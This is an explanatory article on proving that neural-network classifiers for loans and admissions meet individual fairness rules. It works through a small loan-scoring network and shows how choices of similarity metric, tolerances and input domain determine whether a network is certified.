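# Individual fairness certification as a case study in verifying value-laden specifications

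## What does it mean to certify that a classifier treats similar people similarly?

Individual fairness certification is a branch of software verification that aims to prove mathematically that an automated decision system gives similar people similar decisions. Most of these systems are neural networks, which are functions with many numerical settings that training has fitted to past data. They are typically used to score people for loans, jobs or university places. Computer scientists proposed the fairness rule in 2011, and methods for proving that a given model obeys it date from about 2020. Every such proof has to assume which people count as similar, a question that mathematics cannot settle.

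Suppose a man and a woman with the same income, debts and repayment record apply to a bank for the same loan, and the bank's program scores the man higher. Most people would call this unfair. To rule it out, the bank could compare the scores of many such pairs, but there are too many possible applicants to test them all. A proof would have to cover every pair, including people who have never applied. It therefore requires exact definitions of which pairs count as alike and how far apart two scores can be before the treatment counts as different.

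### A rule about pairs of people

The bank's program is a classifier. It takes a description of a person, with features such as income and debt, and assigns the person to a class such as "lend" or "refuse". Many classifiers first compute a score. Here the score is a number between 0 and 1 for the probability of the favourable outcome, and the bank lends to everyone whose score is above a cutoff. Sex is a protected attribute in this example, meaning a characteristic, like race or religion, on which the decision should not improperly depend.

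Deleting the protected attribute from the application form does not help much, because other features can carry the same information. A lender that refuses whole neighbourhoods where mostly poor or non-white people live has no need to ask about race. Dwork, Hardt and colleagues (2011), in *Fairness Through Awareness*, therefore proposed comparing people directly. They assume a similarity metric, a function d that gives each pair of people a number for how different they are for the task at hand, with zero meaning no relevant difference. Whoever builds the metric may take the protected attribute into account, hence the "awareness" in the title. Their rule is that for every two people x and y,

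D(Mx, My) ≤ d(x, y).

Here M is the classifier, which gives each person a probability for each outcome, and D measures how far apart two people's probabilities are. This kind of bound is called a Lipschitz condition, which means the output may not change faster than the input. With only two outcomes and the simplest D that Dwork and colleagues consider, D is the difference between the two people's chances of the favourable outcome.

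Fleisher (2021), in *What's Fair about Individual Fairness?*, gives an example from university admissions. Two applicants come from the same high school and have similar grades and test scores, but one has a less wealthy family. The metric gives family wealth no weight, so the distance between them is 0.01. The classifier, perhaps because it learned from past admissions, gives the wealthier applicant a score of 0.9 and the other 0.7. The gap of 0.2 is twenty times what the rule allows, so the classifier fails. Fleisher points out that this verdict depends on a prior moral judgment that family wealth is irrelevant to admission, and he builds a wider philosophical objection on this dependence. If the metric had counted wealth and put the applicants 0.25 apart, the same scores would have passed.

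The rule limits only differences in treatment, so a bank that refused everyone would satisfy it. Dwork and colleagues note that such a trivial solution always exists. They therefore have the bank choose, from all the classifiers that satisfy the rule, the one that minimises its own expected loss. They show that this choice is a linear program, a type of optimisation problem that computers solve efficiently.

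Group fairness, the more widely used approach, compares statistics such as approval rates or error rates between groups. A bank can equalise approval rates while deliberately approving the minority applicants least likely to repay, which the pairwise rule can forbid. But if the metric follows credit scores and most members of a minority have low scores, the bank can obey the pairwise rule and still lend to few of them. Binns (2020), in *On the Apparent Conflict Between Individual and Group Fairness*, argues that such conflicts arise from applying the two measures bluntly and that their underlying principles are compatible.

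### The version that verifiers check

Dwork and colleagues designed their rule mainly for building fair classifiers, but remarked that one could also use it to certify an existing one. John, Vijaykeerthy and Saha (2020), in *Verifying Individual Fairness in Machine Learning Models*, took up the task for some simpler types of model, with a rule that has two thresholds. Benussi, Patane and colleagues (2022), in *Individual Fairness Guarantees for Neural Networks*, carried it over to neural networks. In their notation a network f is ε-δ individually fair, with respect to a metric d, if for every two inputs x′ and x″

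d(x′, x″) ≤ ε implies |f(x′) − f(x″)| ≤ δ.

Two people count as similar if the distance between them is at most ε (epsilon), and the scores of similar people may differ by at most δ (delta).

Benussi and colleagues describe the ε-δ rule as a slight variation on the Lipschitz condition, but a pair can satisfy one and violate the other. Under the Lipschitz condition, the allowed score gap grows with distance, so people 0.01 apart may get scores up to 0.01 apart, and people 0.3 apart may get scores up to 0.3 apart. The ε-δ rule allows the same gap, δ, for every pair within ε and places no direct limit on pairs further apart. A classifier that meets the Lipschitz condition also meets the ε-δ rule with δ equal to ε, since the score gap for any pair within ε is at most their distance, which is at most ε. The converse fails because, with both numbers at 0.05, the ε-δ rule lets two applicants with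 no relevant difference receive scores 0.05 apart, which the Lipschitz condition forbids. Fleisher's two applicants violate the ε-δ rule at those settings but would satisfy it if the university raised δ to 0.25.

The metric can be simple. One that Benussi and colleagues use is a weighted sum of the differences between two people's features, with a weight of zero on the protected features. John and colleagues instead set a separate threshold for each group of features, so a bank might count two applicants as similar if their ages differ by at most two years and their incomes by at most some fixed sum. If the threshold is unlimited for sex and zero for everything else, applicants who differ only in sex must get the same treatment, which is the rule for the man and woman at the bank.

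A limit on score differences is weaker than a limit on decisions. If the bank lends above 0.5 and δ is 0.05, two applicants with scores of 0.52 and 0.48 satisfy the rule, but only one of them gets a loan. For classifiers, John and colleagues require that similar people receive the same class, which prevents this but can be too strict. If features vary continuously and the metric tolerates a small difference in each, any classifier that approves some people and refuses others has a boundary, and two nearly identical applicants on opposite sides of it break the rule. Verifying scores avoids this problem, but the proof then doesn't cover the effect of the cutoff.

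### What a verifier delivers

In verification, a specification is a formal statement of the property to prove, typically made up of a condition on the input and a condition on the output. *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (2021) gives the example of a function that returns its input unchanged and the claim that, whenever the input is within 0.1 of 1, the output is at least 1. The claim is false because the input 0.99 meets the input condition but not the output condition. A fairness specification has the same structure, except that the input is a pair of people. It consists of the metric, the two tolerances and the input domain, which is the set of possible applicants the claim covers.

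A verifier is a program that tries to determine whether a network satisfies a specification. The survey *Algorithms for Verifying Deep Neural Networks* (2019) allows for three answers: the property holds, it is violated, or the result is unknown. A proof that the property holds is a certificate. A violation comes with a counterexample, which for fairness is a pair of applicants who are similar under the specification but whom the network treats differently. *Fairify* (Biswas and Rajan, 2022) presents a verifier for neural networks that aims to return either a certificate or a counterexample. Benussi and colleagues solve an optimisation problem to compute an upper bound on the score gap between any two people within ε of each other. The network then has a certificate for every δ at or above that bound.

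The reliability of a verifier's answer depends on its soundness and completeness. A verifier is sound if every property it declares true is true, and complete if it declares every true property true. John and colleagues also expect a complete verifier always to finish, with either a proof of fairness or a real biased pair. Soundness matters more to anyone relying on a certificate, because an unsound verifier may certify a network that discriminates, while an incomplete one may inconvenience the bank by failing to certify a fair network.

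Completeness is hard to achieve. John and colleagues point out that the fairness question is undecidable for arbitrary programs, meaning that no procedure can answer it correctly in every case. They also show that it is NP-hard even when the model is a polynomial of degree two, so no efficient general method is known. Their own verifiers are sound but incomplete, except for linear models, where they can be both sound and complete if the user accepts a running time that may grow exponentially.

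A verifier that is sound in theory can also fail in practice. *SoundnessBench* (2024) is a set of tests for verifiers, motivated by the fact that bugs in the code can make such a verifier accept a false claim. *No Soundness in the Real World* (2025) presents an attack that misleads every sound verifier known to the researchers. It exploits differences between the full-precision network that a verifier analyses and the network that actually runs. A bank would therefore want to know that the program it runs computes the same scores as the one in the proof.

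Certificates also differ in how many people they cover. Most work on verifying neural networks has concerned local guarantees. For example, a verifier might prove that no small change to a particular image alters its label. A local fairness guarantee would show, for each applicant in the bank's files, that anyone similar would get a similar score. A new applicant who resembles nobody in the files would have no protection. A global guarantee covers every pair in the input domain, and John and colleagues and Benussi and colleagues both argue that individual fairness should be understood as global. A global guarantee is harder to prove because neither member of the pair is fixed in advance.

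Global proofs exist for neural networks. Benussi and colleagues obtained bounds on four standard datasets, for networks of up to thousands of neurons. *Correct-By-Construction* (2025) describes a way to train networks that provably satisfy global individual fairness. Tests of the trained networks found no unfair treatment on any dataset, which is consistent with the proofs.

Even a "global" guarantee covers only a limited domain, which John and colleagues define by giving each feature a permitted range. Someone whose income lies outside the permitted range has no guarantee. Defining the domain this way is convenient, but it also admits combinations that no real person has, such as a 20-year-old with 40 years in the same job. A network can therefore fail certification because of a pair of applicants who could not exist.

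### Whether the specification is the right one

Engineers distinguish verification from validation. In NASA's systems engineering guidance, verification answers the question "Was the end product realized right?" and validation answers "Was the right end product realized?" According to the software engineering post *the difference between verification and validation* (2010), validation checks whether the specification captures what the customer needs, and verification checks whether the system meets the specification.

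A fairness certificate verifies that a network meets its specification, but not that the specification is fair. Suppose the bank supplied a metric that placed every man further than ε from every woman. The ε-δ rule would then put no direct limit on the gap between a man's score and a woman's, so a flawless verifier could certify a network that marked all women down. The proof would be correct, and a person would have to read the metric to find the fault.

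Validation is also harder here than for a spacecraft. NASA validates a product by running it under realistic conditions with typical users, which often reveals whether it fails to do its job. A bank could run its certified network for years without learning whether the metric was right, because people who disagree about whether, for example, a gap in employment makes two applicants different can look at the same loan decisions and still disagree.

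Dwork and colleagues acknowledged that their framework depends heavily on the metric. Ideally, they wrote, the metric expresses the ground truth about who is similar to whom. Failing that, it may reflect the best approximation society agrees on. They assumed the metric would be public and open to discussion and continual refinement. They expected it would typically come from outside the company making the decisions, such as from a regulator that might impose it or a civil rights organisation that might propose it. This fits the rest of their design, which aims to guarantee fairness without trusting the company.

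They had some grounds for thinking this feasible, since lenders already compare people by credit score and some colleges combine grades and test results into a single measure. Dwork observed in the abstract of a talk on the work that such metrics are often hidden, and she described exposing them to public debate as part of the point. But the 2011 paper calls justifying access to a metric "one of the most challenging aspects of our framework".

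The mathematics works for any metric. Dwork and colleagues describe their machinery as "agnostic" about whether the metric is correct, and they consider this an advantage because people can adjust the metric deliberately. Their example is that some admissions offices add points to the test scores of disadvantaged students. A society that changed its mind about which differences matter could keep the same methods and replace only the metric. But the proof also holds when the metric is mistaken or self-serving.

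Nine years later, Binns judged that the difficulty of obtaining a metric had arguably held back the practical use of individual fairness. Benussi and colleagues need a metric before they can begin computing a certificate. They say that a domain expert provides it, and in their experiments they use metrics that a program can learn from data.

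## How does a verifier turn the fairness rule into a proof?

Once people supply a metric, tolerances and an input domain, the rest of the proof is arithmetic. The arithmetic is easiest to follow on a network small enough to check by hand.

Suppose a bank scores loan applicants with

f = ReLU(0.6·income + 0.4·tenure − 0.2).

Tenure is the time an applicant has spent at one address. The bank has rescaled both features to run from 0 to 1, and group membership, such as ethnicity, is not an input. ReLU, a common building block of neural networks, leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. An applicant with 0.5 on both features has a weighted sum of 0.3 + 0.2 − 0.2 = 0.3, so the score is 0.3. An applicant with 0.2 on both scores zero.

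The bank wants a proof that two applicants' scores differ by at most 0.15 whenever their incomes and tenures each differ by at most 0.1. In terms of the ε-δ rule, ε is 0.1, δ is 0.15, and the distance between two applicants is the larger of their income and tenure differences.

Every part of this claim is a premise that somebody at the bank chose, including the rescaling. If an income of 1 stood for £100,000 a year and a tenure of 1 for 20 years, differences of £10,000 in income and two years in tenure would count as equally negligible. The bank also gave group membership no weight in the metric, so applicants from different groups with the same income and tenure are at distance zero. They pass automatically because the network computes the same score for both. The calculation doesn't account for the possibility that members of one group move house more often than members of another and so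 have shorter tenures.

### Why the proof needs two copies of the network

Most verifiers are designed for questions about one input, but judging whether a score of 0.3 is fair requires knowing what similar applicants received. When Biswas and Rajan tried to run fairness queries through a framework that combines several existing verifiers, they found that it could handle only queries about one input.

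Khedr and Shoukry (2022) point out in *CertiFair* that fairness is a hyperproperty, a term from program verification for a property that one can judge only by comparing several runs of a program. Program verifiers already handled such properties by joining two copies of the program and checking the combined "product program" with ordinary tools. Khedr and Shoukry joined two copies of a network in the same way.

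Their product network takes one long input that lists the first applicant's features and then the second's. If W is the table of weights in some layer of the original network, the corresponding layer of the product network has the weights

[ W 0 ]
[ 0 W ]

The zeros keep the copies separate, so the first applicant's features affect only the first score. A final layer then compares the two results. Khedr and Shoukry mainly check classes, so their final layer outputs 0 if both applicants get the same class and 1 otherwise. For a rule about scores, the final layer can instead output the absolute score gap |f(x) − f(x′)|, as it does when they train networks to be fair. ReLU units can also compute this gap, because |a| = ReLU(a) + ReLU(−a).

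For the bank, the product network takes four numbers, two incomes and two tenures. The verifier checks whether the output can exceed 0.15 when the incomes are within 0.1 of each other and the tenures are too. This is now a question about one input to one network, but the verifier must still accept conditions that link the numbers in that input, since "within 0.1 of each other" is not a range for any single number.

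Checking only the neighbourhoods of known applicants would be easier but can mislead. For one network that Khedr and Shoukry trained on census data, they divided the input space into regions. Local checks found no violation around the training data, but the global check certified only about 66% of the regions.

### From an inconclusive bound to a certificate

Income and tenure vary continuously, so the verifier computes bounds because it can't try every pair. Interval bound propagation, the method that needs the least computation, passes a range of possible values through the network one layer at a time. In the loan network the weighted sum lies between −0.2 and 0.8, so each score lies between 0 and 0.8, and the method guarantees only that two scores differ by at most 0.8. This bound is correct but useless, because it doesn't account for the similarity between the two applicants.

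Intervals also lose such connections inside a single network. In *Provable Fairness Repair for Deep Neural Networks*, Ma, Xuan and colleagues (2026) give an example with two inputs and two hidden units, where the interval method allows an output as low as −1.8. That output would require both hidden units to equal 14 at once, which no input achieves. Direct calculation gives a true minimum of −0.6.

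Khedr and Shoukry use a verifier called PeregriNN, which keeps more of the connections. It replaces each ReLU with a triangle. Let z be the weighted sum entering the unit and y the output, and suppose z can range from l, which is negative, to u, which is positive. The triangle consists of all points that satisfy

y ≥ 0, y ≥ z, and y ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l).

This triangle contains every output the real unit can produce and many that it can't. But using it makes all the conditions linear, so a computer can very quickly find the largest score gap they allow.

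In the loan network l is −0.2 and u is 0.8, so the upper edge of the triangle is y ≤ 0.8(z + 0.2). The weighted sums of two similar applicants differ by at most 0.6 × 0.1 + 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.1. The worst case under these conditions is a pair with weighted sums of 0.1 and 0, such as an applicant with 0.3 on both features and another with 0.2 on both. Within the triangle, the first applicant's score can be as high as 0.8 × 0.3 = 0.24 and the second's can be as low as zero, so the bound on the gap is 0.24.

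Since 0.24 exceeds the tolerance of 0.15, the bank has no certificate yet. It has no counterexample either, because the real network gives these applicants 0.1 and 0, a gap within the tolerance. The 0.24 comes entirely from the corner that the triangle added.

The verifier can remove the error by splitting the problem into cases. A ReLU unit is active when its weighted sum is positive and inactive otherwise, and in either case its output follows a straight line, so no approximation is needed. With one unit for each of the two applicants, there are four cases. The two weighted sums, z₁ and z₂, differ by at most 0.1.

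| First applicant's unit | Second applicant's unit | Score gap | Largest possible gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| active | active | difference between z₁ and z₂ | 0.10 |
| active | inactive | z₁, where z₂ is at most 0 | 0.10 |
| inactive | active | z₂, where z₁ is at most 0 | 0.10 |
| inactive | inactive | 0 | 0 |

No similar pair can have scores more than 0.10 apart, so the verifier certifies the network. The bound is exact because an applicant with 0.6 on both features and one with 0.5 on both are similar, and they score 0.4 and 0.3.

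Splitting gets slow because each extra unit can double the number of cases. A network with 40 hidden units has 80 in its product, so there can be up to 2⁸⁰ combinations, or about 10²⁴. Verifiers avoid most of them, since the bounds often show that a unit cannot switch within some region or that a whole branch contains no violation. But Khedr and Shoukry note that the problem is NP-hard for ReLU networks too, so no method will work on every network in practice.

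Engineers also make choices, such as how tightly to approximate a unit and which one to split first, that affect whether the verifier finishes. If the method is sound, these choices can't produce a false certificate, since each approximation only adds possibilities for the verifier to rule out. Soundness doesn't provide the same protection for the bank's choices of 0.1 and 0.15, because they change the claim being proved.

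### One optimisation problem for every pair

Benussi and colleagues solve a mixed-integer linear program, an optimisation problem in which every condition is linear but some variables must be whole numbers. Both applicants are variables in the problem, so any approximation of the network must hold for both at once over the whole input domain, not only near a particular applicant.

A network usually contains curves that a linear program can't represent directly. Benussi and colleagues cut the range of each activation function, the non-linear step in a unit, into short intervals and enclose the curve on each interval between two straight lines, a chord and a tangent. Variables that can only be 0 or 1 record which interval applies. For ReLU this encoding is exact, because the function consists of two straight pieces. On the loan network, with the bank's simple metric, the method would therefore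 give the same answer of 0.10.

A typical classifier ends with a sigmoid, a smooth function that turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. When the specification limits the gap between scores, the verifier has to approximate this curve too. Two applicants whose values before the sigmoid are 0 and 1 get probabilities of about 0.50 and 0.73, while values of 4 and 5 give about 0.98 and 0.99, so the same difference before the sigmoid can produce a large gap in treatment or almost none. Benussi and colleagues report that approximating the curve with 32 grid points gives a maximum error on the order of 0.00001.

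Biswas and Rajan can leave out the sigmoid because their rule concerns the class each person is assigned. Two people are assigned different classes when one has a positive value before the sigmoid and the other has a negative one, so the solver only has to compare signs. The decision about what counts as different treatment therefore also determines what the verifier has to calculate.

The metric can be another source of curves. Benussi and colleagues often use a Mahalanobis distance, which lets differences in several features count jointly:

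d(x′, x″) = √((x′ − x″)ᵀ S (x′ − x″)).

S is a table of weights. With two features, the differences this metric allows form an ellipse, and a linear program can't express its curved edge. Benussi and colleagues therefore rotate the coordinates to match the ellipse's axes and draw a box around it. If Λᵢ is the weight along axis i, the box includes differences of up to ε/√Λᵢ along that axis. Every pair that is similar under the metric falls inside the box, so a bound that holds for the box also holds for those pairs.

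The corners of the box also contain pairs that are not similar under the metric. Suppose the bank had used ordinary straight-line distance, which is the Mahalanobis distance with equal weights, and kept ε at 0.1. The box would let income and tenure each differ by 0.1, so it would include a pair of applicants at 0.5 and 0.6 on both features, although the distance between them is about 0.14. The largest score gap over the box is 0.10, while the largest gap among pairs within a distance of 0.1 is 0.1 × √(0.6² + 0.4²), or about 0.072. With a tolerance of 0.08, the network would meet the specification, but the verifier would not certify it and would return a "counterexample" whose two applicants are too far apart to count as similar under the bank's metric.

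The excess grows with the number of features. When the metric gives weight to n directions, a corner of the box lies at √n times the permitted distance, which is more than six times for n = 40. A user who gets a counterexample from such a verifier should compute the pair's actual distance and run both applicants through the actual network before concluding that the network is unfair. A certificate needs no such check, because a proof for the larger set of pairs also covers every permitted pair.

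Benussi and colleagues call their method "anytime" because a user can stop the solver early and still have valid upper and lower bounds on the answer to the enlarged problem. The upper bound certifies the model for any tolerance at least that large. A lower bound above the bank's tolerance doesn't prove a violation, because it may be that high only because of a pair in the corner of the box.

### What the theorem guarantees

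Let δ* be the largest score gap in the enlarged problem. In their main theorem, Benussi and colleagues prove that the network satisfies the ε-δ rule over the whole input domain for any δ of at least δ*.

Khedr and Shoukry prove that a network satisfies its fairness property whenever the product network has no counterexamples. This follows because a counterexample for the product network is an unfairly treated pair for the original network, and a sound and complete verifier would find one if it existed.

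Both results take the metric and the input domain as given. Benussi and colleagues assume a nonnegative distance and a bounded input domain.

The tolerance δ has a slightly different role in the two methods. Khedr and Shoukry build the output condition into the query, so someone must choose δ before the verifier can return yes or no. The optimisation of Benussi and colleagues uses ε but not δ. It returns a number, and a person then decides whether a gap of that size is acceptable. For the loan network, the calculation of 0.10 does not use the bank's chosen tolerance of 0.15.

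The printed theorem defines δ* as the gap between the real network's scores for the optimal pair. But the guarantee requires the optimal value of the enlarged problem, which can be larger, and the proof in the appendix uses that value. In the triangle calculation for the loan network, for example, the worst pair had a bound of 0.24 and a real gap of 0.10.

Two other errors concern the box. The final formulation has ε² where the derivation gives ε, and with ε at 0.1 this would shrink the box to a tenth of its proper width and leave out many similar pairs. The appendix also reverses the implication, stating that every pair in the box is similar when the proof needs every similar pair to be in the box. The derivation in the main text is correct and supports the theorem, but a programmer who copied the printed formula could build a verifier that issues false certificates.

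### How large a network a verifier can handle

The networks in the 2022 papers were small even by the standards of the time. Khedr and Shoukry got their best results from networks with two hidden layers of 20 neurons each, or 30 for a German credit dataset. Benussi and colleagues mostly certified networks with one to four layers of 8 to 64 neurons, stopping the solver after 180 seconds. Their largest network had two layers of 2,048 neurons.

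The solver produced usable bounds for even the largest networks within the three minutes, but the bounds tended to rise with network size. Benussi and colleagues think this is most likely because the solver had more left to do on bigger problems when time ran out. A high bound on a large network may therefore reflect an incomplete proof rather than unfair scoring. Using the solver during training to make networks fairer took about three hours per network on average, compared with half a minute or less for training without it.

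Biswas and Rajan collected 25 networks that other people had built, many of them from Kaggle, a website where data scientists share models. The networks had between 10 and 318 neurons and predicted income, credit risk or whether a bank's customer would take up a deposit account. The basic specification was that two people who differ only in a protected attribute must get the same class.

An SMT solver is a program that determines whether a set of logical and arithmetic conditions can all be true at once. In the Fairify paper's experiments, a solver working alone, with 30 hours for each network, settled one of the 25. The paper's verifier, Fairify, makes the problem smaller before calling the solver. It divides the input domain into regions and, within each, removes neurons that are always inactive there. In the loan network, for example, anyone with income and tenure both at or below 0.2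 has a weighted sum of at most zero. The neuron is inactive throughout that region, so the verifier could delete it and conclude that everyone there scores zero.

If the specification lets similar people differ on a non-protected feature, Fairify does not divide that feature, because a dividing line could separate two similar applicants and no check would then compare them. The bank's specification tolerates small differences in both features, so Fairify couldn't use the shortcut there.

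In the main experiment, Fairify had 30 minutes per network and found violations in 19 of the 25. Biswas and Rajan call these 19 networks "verified", by which they mean that Fairify reached a verdict. They then gave the six undecided networks an hour each and used smaller regions, and Fairify found violations in three more. In total, 22 networks had counterexamples, three remained undecided, and none was certified over the whole input domain.

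The results are lopsided partly because one bad pair is enough to prove a violation, while a certificate requires every region to pass. One credit network with 24 neurons passed in 199 of its 201 regions and failed in the other two. A network's size alone doesn't predict how hard it is to verify. Fairify found a counterexample in the 318-neuron network within half an hour, but in an hour it could not decide any of the regions it tried in a 40-neuron census network.

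Some counterexamples are improbable applicants. In one case, Fairify returned two 89-year-olds who work 59 hours a week and, according to Biswas and Rajan, differ only in race. It found the pair in about 21 seconds, after removing 86% of the network's neurons for that region. Whether such a pair counts against the network depends on the ranges someone set for age and working hours.

If Fairify still can't reach a result for a region, it can also remove neurons that stayed inactive across 1,000 simulated inputs and look unimportant by other measures. Removing them relies on a guess that they don't matter, so a proof obtained this way covers only the reduced network, not the original that a bank might still be using. Biswas and Rajan suggest that developers deploy the reduced network.

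*Correct-By-Construction* lists 19 of Fairify's 25 networks as falsified, six as undecided and none as verified. These are the results of the 30-minute run, and they omit the three violations found in the longer run. The paper also misreports the results for one census network, giving 15 regions as falsified and the time as 178 minutes. Biswas and Rajan's table lists 15 regions as certified, six as undecided and an average time of 178 seconds per region. The figure in seconds fits the experiment, since 21 regions at that rate take about an hour.

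The paper proposes trying to preserve fairness during training instead of verifying a finished network. Its method starts with a network that is provably fair because it has barely learned anything, then randomly changes some people's recorded protected attribute as the network trains. It sets the probability of a change so that, on average, the updates should not make the network depend on that attribute.

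Fairify certified all six starting networks, which had five hidden layers and 124 hidden neurons each. The fastest certification took 2.3 minutes and the slowest, for the census data network, took 38.1. But the census network was only 75.4% accurate, close to the accuracy of predicting the more common answer for everyone. These certificates show that Fairify can certify networks of this size when they have little to distinguish people by.

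The guarantee for the trained networks is less secure. The paper's theorem is that, under conditions on its average updates, a network "is expected to be individually fair" after one update. The supporting argument uses a linear approximation for small steps. A later proposition turns this expectation into a guarantee for the trained network. But an average update of zero does not ensure that any particular update is zero, so the proposition needs more argument than the paper supplies.

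The experiments do not close this gap. The tests found no unfair treatment, but they covered only people in the test data, and Fairify was not run again. The results are therefore good evidence that the training works, but only for people like those in the data. Accuracy on the census data was about 83%, nearly the same as with ordinary training, and the method also handled a network with about 8.4 million parameters, far more than any in Fairify's collection. *Correct-By-Construction* mentions a newer verifier, FairQuant, which refines its bounds step by step, but reports that verifiers of this kind still leave part of the input space undecided.

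Ma and colleagues start from a network known to discriminate and a list of people the network treats unfairly. Their method computes bounds over each listed person's neighbourhood, meaning everyone similar to that person. It adjusts the earlier layers so that similar people produce more similar inputs to the final layer. It then solves a mixed-integer program for a change to the final layer that provably gives everyone in each of these neighbourhoods the same class.

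Ma and colleagues measured fairness for people their proof does not cover. Their repairs improved it by an average of 95.93% on the full datasets and 93.16% across the input space, compared with 71.44% and 72.67% for the best earlier method. A bank that wanted a certificate for every pair of applicants would still have to run a global verifier on the repaired network.

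## What can change the verdict when the network stays the same?

The bank certified its loan network under a metric that counts both income and tenure. Suppose a housing charity objects that discrimination kept some groups from settling at one address, so tenure partly reflects how landlords treated people and should not count. The bank agrees and redefines similar applicants as those whose incomes differ by at most 0.1, whatever their tenures.

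The network and every applicant's score stay the same, but the verifier must now consider pairs that used to be too far apart to count as similar. For example, one applicant has an income of 0.6 and a tenure of 1, and another has an income of 0.5 and a tenure of 0. The first scores 0.36 + 0.4 − 0.2 = 0.56 and the second scores 0.3 − 0.2 = 0.10, a gap of 0.46. No similar pair has a larger gap, because income can contribute at most 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.06 and tenure at most 0.4. The tolerance is still 0.15, so the network that passed with a worst gap of 0.10 now fails.

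Both verdicts are correct. They don't contradict each other because they concern different sets of pairs, and a better verifier would reproduce both. To pass under the charity's metric, the bank would have to change the network, for example by cutting the weight on tenure from 0.4 to 0.09.

Even if the bank and the charity compromise on the metric, the verdict depends on the details of the compromise. They might agree that similar applicants can differ in tenure by more than 0.1, but only up to some limit. The verdict flips when that limit reaches 0.225, since 0.06 + 0.4 × 0.225 = 0.15. If a tenure of 1 stands for 20 years, 0.225 is four and a half years, so the network passes with a limit of four years and fails with a limit of five.

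Networks trained on real data show the same effect. Khedr and Shoukry divide the input space into partitions, one for each combination of categorical features, which take one of a few fixed values, and report the percentage of partitions with no counterexample. For an ordinary network trained on German credit data, this percentage was 14.81% when similar people could differ only in a protected attribute and 8.64% when their numerical features could also differ slightly. The accuracy and share of positive decisions are identical in the two results, so both probably come from the same network.

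At the extremes, the metric alone decides the verdict. In *Gerrymandering Individual Fairness*, Räz (2023) considers a metric that puts all people at distance zero from each other, and shows that only a classifier that treats everybody identically satisfies the Lipschitz condition under it. He also considers a metric that puts any two different people at distance 1, with features detailed enough to tell everyone apart. Every classifier with scores between 0 and 1 then passes, because no two scores can differ by more than 1.

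### Tolerances and input domains

The metric is only one setting in the bank's specification. The table lists changes to the others while the network stays the same. Pairs of numbers in brackets are income and tenure.

| Specification | Worst similar pair | Their scores | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original: ε = 0.1, δ = 0.15 | (0.6, 0.6) and (0.5, 0.5) | 0.40 and 0.30 | pass |
| ε raised to 0.2 | (0.7, 0.7) and (0.5, 0.5) | 0.50 and 0.30 | fail |
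| δ lowered to 0.08 | (0.6, 0.6) and (0.5, 0.5) | 0.40 and 0.30 | fail |
| Tenure ignored | (0.6, 1) and (0.5, 0) | 0.56 and 0.10 | fail |
| Tenure ignored, only applicants with tenure of at least 0.8 | (0.6, 1) and (0.5, 0.8) | 0.56 and 0.42 | pass |
| Same decision required, loans for scores above 0.35 | (0.6, 0.6) and (0.5, 0.5) | 0.40 and 0.30 | fail |

Under the original metric, the worst gap in this network equals ε for any ε up to 0.8. The network therefore passes whenever δ is at least ε, so a bank that chooses both numbers can always obtain a certificate.

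Benussi and colleagues trained networks on real datasets without the sensitive features and varied ε from 0.01 to 0.25. The certified bound on the score gap rose with ε for every dataset and architecture, and at ε = 0.25 it was above 0.5 for every network. A real gap above 0.5 would put two similar people on opposite sides of the usual cutoff of 0.5. But the bound can be larger than the real gap, so this result shows only that the verifier could not rule out such a pair.

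In the fifth row of the table, the network regains its certificate because the certificate covers fewer applicants. If the bank certifies the network only for applicants with long tenures, the proof no longer covers the newcomers who prompted the charity's complaint.

A network can also fail because the domain is wide enough to include impossible applicants. Wicker, Piratla and Weller (2023), in *Certification of Distributional Individual Fairness*, observe that a global guarantee must ensure fair treatment even for a three-year-old billionaire seeking a small business loan. Covering such applicants also makes the computation harder.

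Wicker and colleagues propose a guarantee between the local and the global kind. It starts from a set of observed people and lets an adversary alter their features, as long as the average size of the alterations stays within a limit, γ. Each altered person has a worst-case gap, which is the largest difference between their score and the score of anyone similar. The certificate bounds the average of these gaps for every alteration within the limit. This covers people who resemble those in the data without giving much weight to people who could not exist. They report certifying networks orders of magnitude larger than earlier methods could.

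But the average can be low even when a few applicants have large gaps. If 95 applicants out of 100 have a worst gap of 0 and the other five have a worst gap of 1, the average is only 0.05. The bank also has to choose γ. A larger γ covers more unusual applicants but makes the guarantee harder to obtain.

### Why identical labels force a constant classifier

The last row of the table fails because it requires equal decisions rather than close scores. A different cutoff would not help, because if every pair within some positive distance must receive the same label and the domain has no gaps, everyone must receive the same label.

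To see why, take an applicant with 0.2 on both features and another with 0.9 on both. They are far apart, but a chain of possible applicants connects them, with 0.3 on both features, then 0.4, and so on. Each step has length 0.1, so neighbors in the chain are similar and must get the same decision. The first and last applicants must therefore get the same decision too. A similar chain connects any two applicants, so the classifier either lends to everyone or refuses everyone. With a smaller ε, the chain needs more steps, but the result is the same.

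The argument requires a connected domain, meaning that any two possible people are joined by a continuous path of other possible people. It also requires that small changes in features produce small distances under the metric. The bank's specification meets both conditions.

This result is known from research on robustness, the study of whether small changes to an input can alter a classifier's answer. In *The Pros and Cons of Adversarial Robustness*, Izza and Marques-Silva (2023) prove that a classifier with real-valued features can be robust everywhere, for any ε above zero, only if it is constant. They also call efforts to certify robustness futile, but that is too strong for fairness in general, because the bank can certify scores instead.

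Fleisher cites a version of the same problem from legal scholarship. Johnson and Jordan argue that when a distance defines likeness, treating like cases alike forbids sharp cutoffs such as a minimum driving age. Two people born a day apart are alike in every way that matters for driving, but under any minimum age there is a day when only the older one may drive.

When the rule limits scores, the chain has a much weaker effect. Each step can change the score by up to δ, so k steps can change it by up to kδ. Ten steps of 0.1 connect the bank's lowest-scoring applicant to its highest-scoring one. With a δ of 0.15, the limit on their difference is 1.5, which doesn't restrict scores between 0 and 1. With a δ of 0.001, the limit would be 0.01, and the network would be nearly constant.

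Researchers have found ways to weaken the requirement while keeping the labels. *Globally-Robust Neural Networks* (2021) adds a third label for when the classifier declines to decide, and counts a pair as a violation only if both inputs get decisions and those decisions differ. The bank could do this by lending to applicants who score above 0.35, refusing those who score below 0.25, and referring everyone else to a loan officer. An approved applicant and a refused one would then always have scores more than 0.10 apart, so the two applicants could not be similar. The officer would still have to treat similar people similarly, but the certificate would not cover the officer's decisions.

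*Verification of Neural Networks' Global Robustness* (2024) instead limits the requirement to inputs the network classifies with at least a certain confidence, and computes the lowest confidence at which the network passes. For the bank, this would protect applicants who score well above the cutoff but guarantee nothing to those closest to it, for whom a small difference matters most.

### What CertiFair's percentages measure

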